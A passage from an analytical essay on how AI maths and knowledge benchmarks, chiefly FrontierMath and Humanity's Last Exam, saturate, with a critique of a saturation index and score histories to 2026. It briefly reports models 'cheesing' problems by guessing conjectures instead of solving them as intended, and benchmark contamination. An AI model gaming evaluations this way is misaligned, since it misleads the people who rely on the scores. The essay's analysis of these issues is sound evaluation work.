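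The time limit matters even more. The builders meant the harder problems to take a specialist hours or days, while the teams had an average of about twelve minutes per problem, although their members could work on several at once. The competition shows what strong mathematicians can do in an afternoon, often outside their own field. For a test of research ability, a more useful comparison would be how many of the problems the right specialist would solve in a week. The competition didn't include Tier 4, which Epoch AI hadn't yet finished.

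### Answers without proofs

The most serious objection to treating FrontierMath as a measure of research ability is that it doesn't require proofs, which take up much of a mathematician's time. A model can spot a pattern, assume that it holds and calculate the right number.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post from early 2025 by a former IMO silver medallist, argues that contests with numerical answers usually call for different skills from contests with proofs. The medallist had helped choose problems for numerical-answer contests and had found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. In one problem from a Hungarian school competition, for example, a grasshopper jumps around the positive whole numbers, landing on each exactly once, and contestants must determine whether its jumps can also have every positive whole-number length exactly once. The answer is yes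 or no, so a guess is right half the time, and all the difficulty lies in the proof. An author could not put such a problem into FrontierMath without turning it into a different problem.

OpenAI's o3-mini failed the grasshopper problem every time the medallist tried it, and the post says that it couldn't solve any recent IMO problem. Yet OpenAI had reported a score of 32% for the same model on FrontierMath. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, replied that this score came from a run with far more reasoning than the public version allowed, which weakens the comparison. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. But according to the post, Glazer had expected a model that scored 25% on FrontierMath to do extremely well at the IMO. Since the benchmark's main developer couldn't predict performance on proofs from its scores, outsiders probably couldn't either.

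*Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) offers direct evidence from fourteen mathematicians who read 29 records of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the records ended in a correct answer. In one, the model reached a correct conjecture by informal reasoning and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. The team calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct solutions, though more than half solved the problem fully as intended. The sample is small and OpenAI supplied it, so it can't give a reliable rate of cheesing for other models or for the whole benchmark.

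A long answer protects less against this than the guessproof rule suggests. Another of the public samples asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with unusual properties, and for its value at 19, which has 25 digits. The official solution uses several theorems to show that the polynomial must belong to the well-known family of Chebyshev polynomials. A solver who suspected this could skip the theorems, adjust the standard formula and calculate all 25 digits correctly.

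Models can also find shortcuts that a problem's author didn't know about. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that one model solved a Tier 4 problem that no other model had solved, apparently by using a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding relevant papers is a research skill, but the author meant to test a different one.

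The builders had a reply to this objection from the start. vEnhance argues that an author can replace "write a proof" with "implement an algorithm in code" when the solver has a computer. The author can choose a question whose answer requires a correct and fairly elaborate calculation, so that a solver who doesn't know the theory wouldn't know what to program. The matrix problem works this way. vEnhance calls the substitute imperfect but says the organisers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose answers looked guessable from a pattern.

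A contributor who commented on the LessWrong post said that the problems vary greatly in how well they resist guessing. This contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a critical requirement, but said that another contributor hadn't fully adopted the rule.

The builders also pointed to the low scores at launch. In *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, Pappas quotes their argument that guessing evidently fails on the overwhelming majority of the problems. This argument was convincing when the best models solved less than 2%, but it weakens as scores rise, because a correct answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it.

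In its interviews with mathematicians, Epoch AI says that solving FrontierMath problems is "not quite the same as constructing original proofs". Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* adds that it can't measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures or generalises existing results. A high FrontierMath score is good evidence that a model can answer advanced mathematical questions posed by someone else, but weaker evidence that it can prove its answers to a mathematician's standard.

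Later tests have examined proofs directly. In one called First Proof, eleven mathematicians asked for proofs of ten minor results from their own unreleased papers. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct. Epoch AI has since built a separate set of unsolved problems, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom. For these, a model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

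## The case that every fixed test is used up

Mathematicians can keep writing harder problems, but a set that Epoch AI has already released stays the same while models improve. On this view, a harder exam only delays the point at which models score near the maximum. El Filali and Bedar write that benchmarks are "born impossible and die saturated", and that this cycle used to take years but now takes months. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark typically lasts one to three years, which is why it combines many tests into a single index of capability.

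### How a test wears out without a leak

Ordinary progress can use up a test, even if nobody cheats or sees the questions in advance. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, 300 medium ones and 200 hard ones. Two early models answer 50% and 60% of the easy questions and none of the others, so they score 25% and 30%. Two later models answer every easy and medium question, plus 50% and 60% of the hard ones, so they score 90% and 92%. In each pair, the better model leads by ten percentage points on the questions that separate the two, but the gap in the overall score shrinks from five points to two.

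*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes this erosion in general terms. As models improve, the easiest questions stop being informative first, and the useful part of the test shrinks. Builders then need people who work near the limit of their field to write a replacement. Those people have to predict which questions will still be too hard for a model that has mastered most of the old test, and settle on correct answers in areas where specialists may disagree.

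Developers can use up a test faster by training models to do well on it. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also writes that he has lost trust in benchmarks because their tasks have checkable answers too, so a lab can generate similar tasks and train on those.

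Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account to Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). From what he hears, every company has teams that build new training tasks, with enormous freedom in what to build. Because these teams want the model to do well on the published tests at release, they take inspiration from those tests, perhaps without meaning to.

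*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this kind of optimisation, which doesn't involve training on the test's own questions, "benchmaxxing". It calls contamination of the training data "benchleaking", and also reports conclusive evidence of that. When shown a few questions from a test, some models wrote out other questions from it, along with the answers. Even if such leaks stopped, developers could still train on close imitations of the questions.

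Karpathy and Sutskever know the industry from the inside, but neither offers measurements, and Sutskever presents his account only as a possible explanation. The pressure is also unlikely to be equal on every test. A lab can generate as many programming puzzles as it wants and check them automatically, but thousands of new questions like the one about a hummingbird's tendons would be much harder to produce. Training on imitations of FrontierMath problems may simply teach a model a lot of mathematics, which is not obviously a flaw in the test.

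### A study of sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues set out to find which design choices make a test last. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept tests that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current table of results, but excluded tests with images or sound. They found two more candidates in 186 highly cited papers, then added tests to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English.

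The final 60 include MMLU, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. A group of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each test, such as its age, its number of questions, who wrote them and whether the answers are public, and a second person reviewed each entry. Of the 60 tests, 29 (48%) had high or very high saturation. The selection rules favour tests that developers like to report, so this percentage should not be applied to benchmarks in general.

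In the study, Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the test's maximum. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, because a better model may still pull ahead. Their slides for the machine-learning conference ICML cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a test on which stagnation later ended.

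### The saturation index

To turn the definition into a number, the team compares the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$. It first estimates the standard error of each score, which is roughly how far the score would move if the builders had drawn a different set of similar questions:

$$\text{SE}(s)\approx\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=n^{\alpha}.$$

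Here $n$ is the number of questions and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. With $\alpha=1$, this is the textbook formula. The team uses $\alpha=0.5$, so that the size of a test does not dominate the result. It then divides the gap between the two models by the standard error of that gap, and converts the answer into an index between 0 and 1:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\text{SE}(s_1)^2+\text{SE}(s_5)^2}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}.$$

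A small gap gives an index near 1. The team calls saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

Take an exam the size of Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions, on which the best model scores 61% and the fifth-best 57%. With $\alpha=0.5$, the effective number of questions is $\sqrt{2500}=50$, and the standard error of the gap is

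$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61\times0.39+0.57\times0.43}{50}}\approx0.098,$$

or 9.8 points. The four-point gap is only 0.41 of that, so the index is $e^{-0.41^2}\approx0.85$, which counts as high saturation. With $\alpha=1$, all 2,500 questions count, and the standard error falls to 1.4 points. The same gap is now 2.9 standard errors, and the index is about 0.0003, which counts as very low.

The models and their answers are the same in both calculations. In general, changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the index to the power $\sqrt{n}$, so the choice of $\alpha$ matters most for large tests.

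Akhtar and colleagues published the figures behind five of the indexes, and the last column below shows the results of applying the formula to them with $\alpha=1$. All five benchmarks move to a lower band. LiveBench is a regularly updated mix of tasks, MATH-500 is a selection of competition problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

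| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

Neither setting is clearly right. With $\alpha=1$, MATH-500 has low saturation, although its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. The textbook formula also doesn't account for differences between test harnesses, which can move a score by a point or more. But $\alpha=0.5$ treats a 2,500-question exam as if it had 50 questions. At that setting, even the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam, which the index places in the low band, would fail the team's own 95% test for a reliable difference. The formula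 also treats the two scores as independent, but the models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, so the gap between them is more reliable than the formula implies.

A more basic problem is that the index has no term for the ceiling. Good estimates of ceilings are rare, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, which means the best model is always at the ceiling. The index therefore measures only how tightly the top models cluster, which is how the team defines stagnation. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, yet its top models score only about 79%. In the worked example, even if errors in the answer key lowered the ceiling to 85%, the best model would still have 24 points of room to improve.

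Even a new test can have a high index. If the best model solves 6 of 300 problems and the fifth-best solves 3, the index is 0.94. The team warns that clustered low scores do not mean that models have solved the task, but the count of 29 does not separate such cases from tests that are near their ceilings.

GPQA Diamond shows how the label can mislead. In the study's data, the best model scored 87.7% and the fifth-best 82.9%, which gives an index of 0.88 for 198 questions. The data sheet lists 564 questions, which would give 0.80. Either value means high saturation, but leading models have since passed 95%, a gain of roughly eight points.

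A high index can also fall again. If a new model scored 75% in the worked example and pushed the others down a place, the fifth-best score might be 58%, and the index would drop from 0.85 to about 0.04. Someone using the test as an early warning could be waiting for just such a jump in the top score, which would come after the test had counted as saturated.

### What helped and what didn't

The team tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster.

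| Hypothesis | Finding |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference between 56 public tests and 4 private ones |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | Higher rate for English, but those tests are 16 months older on average |
| Tests written by people hold up better than machine-generated ones | Expert-written tests do better than crowdsourced ones of similar age; machine-generated tests are too new to judge |
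| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than free-form answers | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | Weak trend with age; no significant link with use once age is taken into account |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference |

Older tests tended to be more saturated, which is the result that best fits the structural argument. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest, so nearly all of the rise is in the oldest group. The trend is not statistically significant on its own. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls it suggestive but says it does not establish a law of benchmark ageing.

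Akhtar and colleagues rely more on a regression that includes all the properties at once. Age and the number of questions were the properties most consistently linked to saturation, and the regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. But with 60 benchmarks and this many properties, a regression can fit the data closely and still predict new cases badly.

The link with test size is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same scores. With scores of 61% and 57%, the index is 0.95 for a test of 250 questions and 0.59 for one of 25,000. Writing more questions still makes sense if the aim is to tell close competitors apart, but a larger test doesn't stay hard for any longer.

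Expert authorship looks more promising. The study found lower saturation in expert-written tests at comparable ages, and named ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, as tests that had survived long exposure. The team treats this finding with caution because the groups differ in age. The ARC-AGI example has also dated quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, lists that model at 97.5% on the test's first version.

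Many builders count on private questions for protection, but the slides list private test sets first among the things that do not prevent saturation. The evidence for this is thin. The study found no benefit from keeping questions private, but its final version included only four private benchmarks, down from eight in an earlier version, which gave it little chance of finding one. If hiding the questions made no difference, four tests picked at random from the 60 in the study would still all avoid the high bands about 6% of the time, so even a perfect record for the private tests would have fallen just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. FrontierMath's held-out problems allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare the same model on problems its developer has and hasn't seen.

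There is better reason to doubt that private questions could protect a test for long. Hiding them prevents memorisation, but models still become more capable, and developers who know the subject and format can still write imitations. The study's data can't show how much saturation comes from such imitation. If developers saturate tests by targeting them, the tests they report most often should be the most saturated, but the study found almost no correlation (0.05) between saturation and the number of reports a test appeared in. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the selection rules had already removed most of the tests that developers rarely report.

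Akhtar and colleagues interpret the age trend as a sign that developers repeatedly optimise for the same tests, but say they haven't identified the cause. General progress would produce the same trend, because researchers wrote the oldest tests for much weaker models. Today's models would do well on those tests even if no developer had ever optimised for them.

### When saturation is a success

A test has not failed if models pass it because they can do the work. Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral in itself, and say that top scores near the ceiling of a valid, well-designed test may show real mastery. They worry about tests on which the top models look alike only because the test can't detect the remaining differences. In their slides, they call saturation worst when a benchmark has known validity problems, because people may then believe that a question about AI's abilities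 has been settled. That could easily happen, since 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality issues.

A saturated test also remains useful in some ways. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that it can serve as a coarse filter, separating weak models from strong ones without ranking the strong ones. El Filali and Bedar say developers can also rerun an old test after changing how they train a model. If the score on MMLU suddenly falls by 20 points, something has gone wrong, even though every leading model passes the test.

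When a test serves as a canary, reaching the ceiling is the signal, so it matters much less that the test can no longer rank models. How the models got there matters more. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks that current models are more like the first. Both students' results are valid evidence of skill at programming contests, but only the second student's result is much evidence of wider talent, and someone who saw only the contest scores couldn't tell the two apart.

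The success reply therefore works best for narrow claims. If models saturate FrontierMath by solving its problems as the authors intended, they can do that kind of mathematics, however much they practiced. Treating the same score as a sign of AGI requires assuming that the skill carries over to other work, and heavy training on similar problems makes that less likely.

### Tests designed to stay hard

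The study is least informative about the strategy behind Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which was to start with questions that almost no model could answer. None of the six hypotheses concerns difficulty at launch. The researchers recorded the best score in each test's original paper but left it out of their regression, so they can't say whether a test that starts at 2% lasts longer than one that starts at 40%, or by how much.

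The team also took only one snapshot of each test, although its hypotheses are about speed. A snapshot shows which tests had closely matched leaders when the team collected its data, but gives little information about how long each test took to reach that point. Humanity's Last Exam did well, with an index of 0.22, but it was less than a year old when the study period ended. Its figures imply a best score of about 38% at the time. A few more model releases could bring the leading scores close together, at 61% and 57%, and the exam would move from the low band to the high one with much room left for scores to rise.

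The study's results on safeguards are the most useful ones for builders. Free-form answers made no visible difference in a fairly even comparison of 31 tests with 28, so there is little reason to expect the mostly short-answer format of Humanity's Last Exam to help it last. Expert authorship may help, and experts wrote both exams.

The claim that every fixed test gets used up rests mainly on the argument that improving models will eventually exhaust any fixed set of questions, since 31 of the 60 benchmarks were outside the high bands when the team assessed them. That argument is hard to dispute if models keep improving, but it doesn't predict how long a test will last. It is consistent with a test lasting two years or thirty, and only the test that lasted thirty would have been of much use as an early warning.

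## How fast the scores rose

The best score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% in January 2025 to 61% in September 2026. On FrontierMath, models solved under 2% of the problems in November 2024. In June 2026, they solved 87% of the problems in the first three tiers, and by the end of September 2026, one model had reportedly solved every problem in Tier 4.

These scores come from several evaluators, who gave the models different tools and sometimes used different versions of the questions. Some of the largest jumps are partly due to these differences, so the tables below list the tools and versions used.

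### Humanity's Last Exam

| Date | Model | Score | Who ran the test | Tools | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | The exam's builders | None | Full set |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini, high setting | 13.4% | The exam's builders | None | Text-only part |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25% | The exam's builders | None | Full set |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | Center for AI Safety | None | Full set |
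| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Google | None | Full set |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 59.1% | Artificial Analysis | Probably none | Full set |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | Artificial Analysis | Probably none | Full set |

The last two scores come from *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The page mentions tools for several other tests, such as code execution for a set of physics problems, but none for this exam.

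Scores rose quickly, but the rise has slowed. The best score gained 40 points in the thirteen months to February 2026, about three a month, and then 13 points in the next seven months, just under two a month. The change of evaluator might partly explain the slowdown. In the results that Phan and colleagues publish through Scale AI, the top score in late November 2026 was only 54.8%, with a margin of error of about two points.

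Tools raise scores less than one might expect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement of September 2026, compares four models that took the exam with tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, Claude Fable 5 63.8% and Claude Opus 5 63.6%, while OpenAI's new model scored 57.2%. Fable 5.1's score is about six points higher than the one Artificial Analysis measured without tools. The two runs may differ in other ways, so six points is a rough estimate of the tools' effect.

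### FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3

| Date | Model | Score | Who ran the test | Tools | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best models at launch | Under 2% | Epoch AI | Python | First version |
| Spring 2025 | o4-mini | 19% | Epoch AI | Python | Version of February 2025 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5, medium setting | 29% | Epoch AI | Python | Same, 290 private problems |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | Epoch AI | Python | Same |
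| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | Epoch AI | Not stated | Same |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | Epoch AI | Python | Corrected version, 285 private problems |

The table leaves out OpenAI's own runs of o3 and o3-mini, which gave higher scores than Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI was not involved in them. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 38% may be slightly too low, because Google's service kept failing on ten of the 290 problems and Epoch AI counted those as wrong after at least ten retries each.

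The 87% for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. It is not directly comparable with the 50% from three months earlier because Epoch AI replaced the question set on 12 June 2026, correcting 123 problems in these three tiers and removing five.

### FrontierMath, Tier 4

The same update corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. The private part of the tier, on which Epoch AI bases its scores, shrank from 48 problems to 41.

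| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved | Who ran the test | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old set** | | | **of 48** | | |
| July 2025 | o4-mini, high setting | 6.3% | 3 | Epoch AI | Python |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 | Epoch AI, by hand | Python, web search |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 | Epoch AI | Python |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 | Epoch AI, by hand | Not stated |
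| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 | Epoch AI | Not stated |
| First half of 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 | Not stated | System built around a model |
| **Corrected set** | | | **of 41** | | |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 | Epoch AI | Python |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | Epoch AI | Python |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% (reported) | All | Epoch AI | Python |

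At launch, most of the leading models solved none of the problems. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, lists Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 among those that scored 0%. The 48% figure comes from AgentWiki's *frontier math*, a weak source. But a score of 23 out of 48 rounds to 48%, and no score out of 41 does, so the system almost certainly took the old 48-problem test.

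Corrections to the questions probably explain much of the jump in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored about 40% on the old set in April, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the new one.

Comparing two models on the corrected set gives a cleaner measure of speed. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored 19.5% when Epoch AI reran it on that set in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released eleven months after GPT-5 Pro, scored 97.6% on the same problems, a gain of 78 points.

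According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report of 12 September, Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The claim about the last problem counts every run of every model, so it doesn't mean that Astra solved everything in one run. Astra's 97.6% is a pass@1 score, which measures success on a single attempt.

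The reported 100% would be a perfect score on a single run. It comes from a copy of Epoch AI's data file on the comparison site LLM Reference, which lists the run as starting on 29 September 2026. A copy is weaker evidence than a published result, and the score may cover only 40 of the 41 problems. Two other scores in the file, 95.0% and 90.0%, fit 38 and 36 out of 40 but no count out of 41, so some runs probably left one problem unscored. Either way, the best models had almost no room left to improve their scores.

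Tier 4 could still rank weaker models. In the same file, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 78.0% in October, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had 39.0%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had 17.1%. Scores also varied among the leaders, with the fifth-best at 87.8%. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, at their preferred setting, would therefore be about 0.41, which they would call moderate, but only the top score matters when the benchmark is used as a canary.

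### What repeated runs suggested

In October 2025, when the best single run on Tiers 1 to 3 had scored 29%, Epoch AI asked how many of the problems existing models could solve at all. A model that solves a problem even once in many tries can produce the necessary ideas, and a later model may well solve that problem every time.

On some other benchmarks, researchers had found that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of k. Each doubling of the number of tries then adds the same number of points, and enough tries would eventually take any model to 100%. Epoch AI found a different pattern in its 32 runs of GPT-5:

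| Number of tries | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each gain was about one point smaller than the one before. If that continued, the next doubling would add half a point and later ones nothing, so GPT-5 would never get past 50%.

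Other models might solve different problems, so Epoch AI pooled all 127 of its runs. Together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models had solved many of the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems had been solved by at least two groups. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system in the pool that could search the web.

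Epoch AI then estimated how many more points repeated runs could add. It allowed about 7 for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for all the other models, which gave an upper limit of 70% if none of these gains overlapped. It set aside another 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond the models of the time.

Epoch AI acknowledged that the method can miss problems that a somewhat better model could solve. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It would succeed about once in 1,000 tries, and would need about 710 tries for an even chance of a single success. After a few dozen runs, such a problem would look the same as an impossible one. But if the model got each step right 90% of the time, it would solve the problem on about one try in three.

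The estimate also depended on the answer key being correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems and that it believed most of the flags were correct. If all of them were, no solver could have scored much more than 67% on the old set, however many times it tried. The limit that Epoch AI found may therefore have been partly due to errors in the test.

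Fable 5's score of 87% corresponds to about 248 problems, at least 83 more than all the pooled runs had solved. The estimate concerned models that existed in October 2025, so this score doesn't refute it. Epoch AI had also corrected 123 problems in the meantime, so the gap doesn't show that Fable 5 could solve 83 problems that earlier models couldn't.

The Tier 4 records set before the correction are easier to interpret, using a simple test that Epoch AI had proposed. If a new model gains points on problems that some earlier run had solved, models have become more reliable, and if it gains them on problems that no model had solved, they have become more capable. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* shows that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems in January 2026, six more than the previous record-holder. No model had solved four of the 15 before, so the gain looks mostly like new ability.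 In March, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, only one of them for the first time, which looks mostly like better reliability. These numbers are so small that a different run of either model could have led to a different interpretation.

Models had collectively solved 19% of Tier 4 by October 2025, 35% by January 2026 and 42% by March. The best single run was four to six percentage points lower each time. The October total would have been too low as an upper limit for forecasts of the next few months, because the best single run had passed it by January.

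### Forecasts and what happened

Phan and colleagues, who had just built Humanity's Last Exam to be hard for AI, wrote in early 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% on it by the end of that year. The best score without tools at the end of 2025 was 38.3%. Gemini 3 Deep Think came within two points of 50% in February 2026.

FrontierMath scores rose faster than mathematicians expected. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, the Fields medallist Terence Tao expected its hardest problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Sixteen months later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved half the problems in the first three tiers. Tao had looked at a selection of the research-level problems, which were harder than average, but by June 2026 few problems in the first three tiers remained unsolved.

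The prediction for Tier 4 was even bolder, that some of its problems might stay unsolved for decades. Within fourteen months of the launch, models had solved every problem in the corrected set, which excludes the seven problems that Epoch AI removed in June 2026.

Forecasts made a few months ahead did better. In October 2025, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gave a 50% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 10% and 20%, and a 28% chance that it would be between 20% and 30%. The best score was 19%. The market was small and used play money, and the best score had already reached 13% when the traders made these predictions, which made the forecast easier.

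In December 2025, Manifold listed a 55% chance that an AI would exceed 85% on FrontierMath before 2028. Fable 5 passed 85% about eighteen months before the deadline, if a score on the corrected set counts. Another market was on whether a score above 80% would come first on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, and it came first on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the best score on Tiers 1 to 3 would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Fable 5 scored 87% just before that period ended, but only on the corrected set. On the old set, the top score in March was 50%, and 70% may never have been possible if a third of the answers were wrong.

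Forecasts for the next few months were roughly right or even too optimistic, but longer-range forecasts were much too cautious. Humanity's Last Exam extrapolated from how quickly models had mastered earlier tests. The mathematicians judged how hard the problems were for people, which turned out to be a poor guide to how long the problems would stay hard for models.

### What drove the rise

Developers changed training, computing power and tools at the same time, so no source can cleanly separate their effects on the scores, though a few comparisons hold some of these factors fixed.

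Extra computation during the test helps. GPT-5.2 solved 17% of Tier 4 at its highest ordinary setting and 31% in the more expensive Pro version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The comparison isn't perfect, because Epoch AI ran the Pro version by hand on the ChatGPT website, where it may have had other tools. Epoch AI also found that the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems at least once in ten runs, the same share that the Pro version solved in a single run.

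More computation improves a given model's score only up to a point. On the easier tiers, GPT-5 had almost stopped improving after 32 tries. GPT-5 Pro, already an expensive setting, scored only 19.5% on the corrected Tier 4, while Astra scored 97.6% at its medium setting with the same Python tool. The names of the settings don't show how much computing each run used, but Astra itself must be much better at mathematics.

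Training on problems with checkable answers is the most likely reason scores rose so fast. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's researchers were delighted five years ago when a model scored 55% on basic arithmetic problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. The article attributes the rapid progress since then partly to mathematics having right and wrong answers. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of this kind of training. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on both reinforcement learning and pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

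Web search seems to have widened the range of problems that models could solve more than it raised their average score. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 with search, in the web app, and without it, in the standard harness. The model solved six problems in each run and eight across the two. On the easier tiers, ChatGPT Agent averaged 27% per try with search, slightly below GPT-5 without it, but it solved 14 problems that no other model could.

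A more elaborate harness can matter far more. Google's AI co-mathematician, which coordinates a model's work on several parts of a problem, scored 48% on Tier 4, while AgentWiki lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 19% by itself. If those figures are right, the harness added 29 points, as much as scores rose between Gemini 3 Pro's release and just before the June correction. Fable 5 and Astra later did much better in Epoch AI's plain harness, so the elaborate one seems to have let Google reach such scores a few months before ordinary runs did.

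### Why the public exam lasted longer

Leaked answers do not seem to be the main reason scores on a test approach the maximum. Anyone can download the questions and answers of Humanity's Last Exam, while most of FrontierMath is unpublished. Yet in September 2026 the best score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam was 61%, and the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was between 97.6% and 100%.

The gap between the two benchmarks is recent. In February 2026, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 48.4%, and in March the best on FrontierMath's first three tiers was 50%. FrontierMath scores moved ahead in June, when Epoch AI corrected its problems. Humanity's Last Exam has had no comparable correction, because its builders put their later fixes into a separate version and left the original 2,500 questions unchanged. The exam therefore seems to have lasted longer partly because its answer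 key contains errors.

That can't be the whole explanation. The builders' own estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the answers would leave a ceiling of roughly 85%, more than 20 points above the best score. Mathematics also seems to have improved faster than the other subjects, as the results of four models that took both tests suggest:

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
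|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 63.6% |

The model with the best score in mathematics has the worst score on the exam. Among the three Claude models, scores on Tier 4 vary by almost 15 points, but scores on the exam vary by less than two, even though mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Perhaps these models already solve most of the exam's mathematics questions that have correct answers, and mainly miss questions in other fields. A model could reach 61.4% by correctly answering all the mathematics questions and about 35% of the rest. Scores by subject would show whether the missed questions are mainly in other fields.

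Questions on subjects such as Palmyrene inscriptions are harder to train for than mathematics problems, because developers can't mass-produce them. A model may also fail to recall facts that were in its training data. A broad exam may have lasted longer because it combines many small subjects that no developer had much reason to work on, rather than because its questions require deep knowledge.

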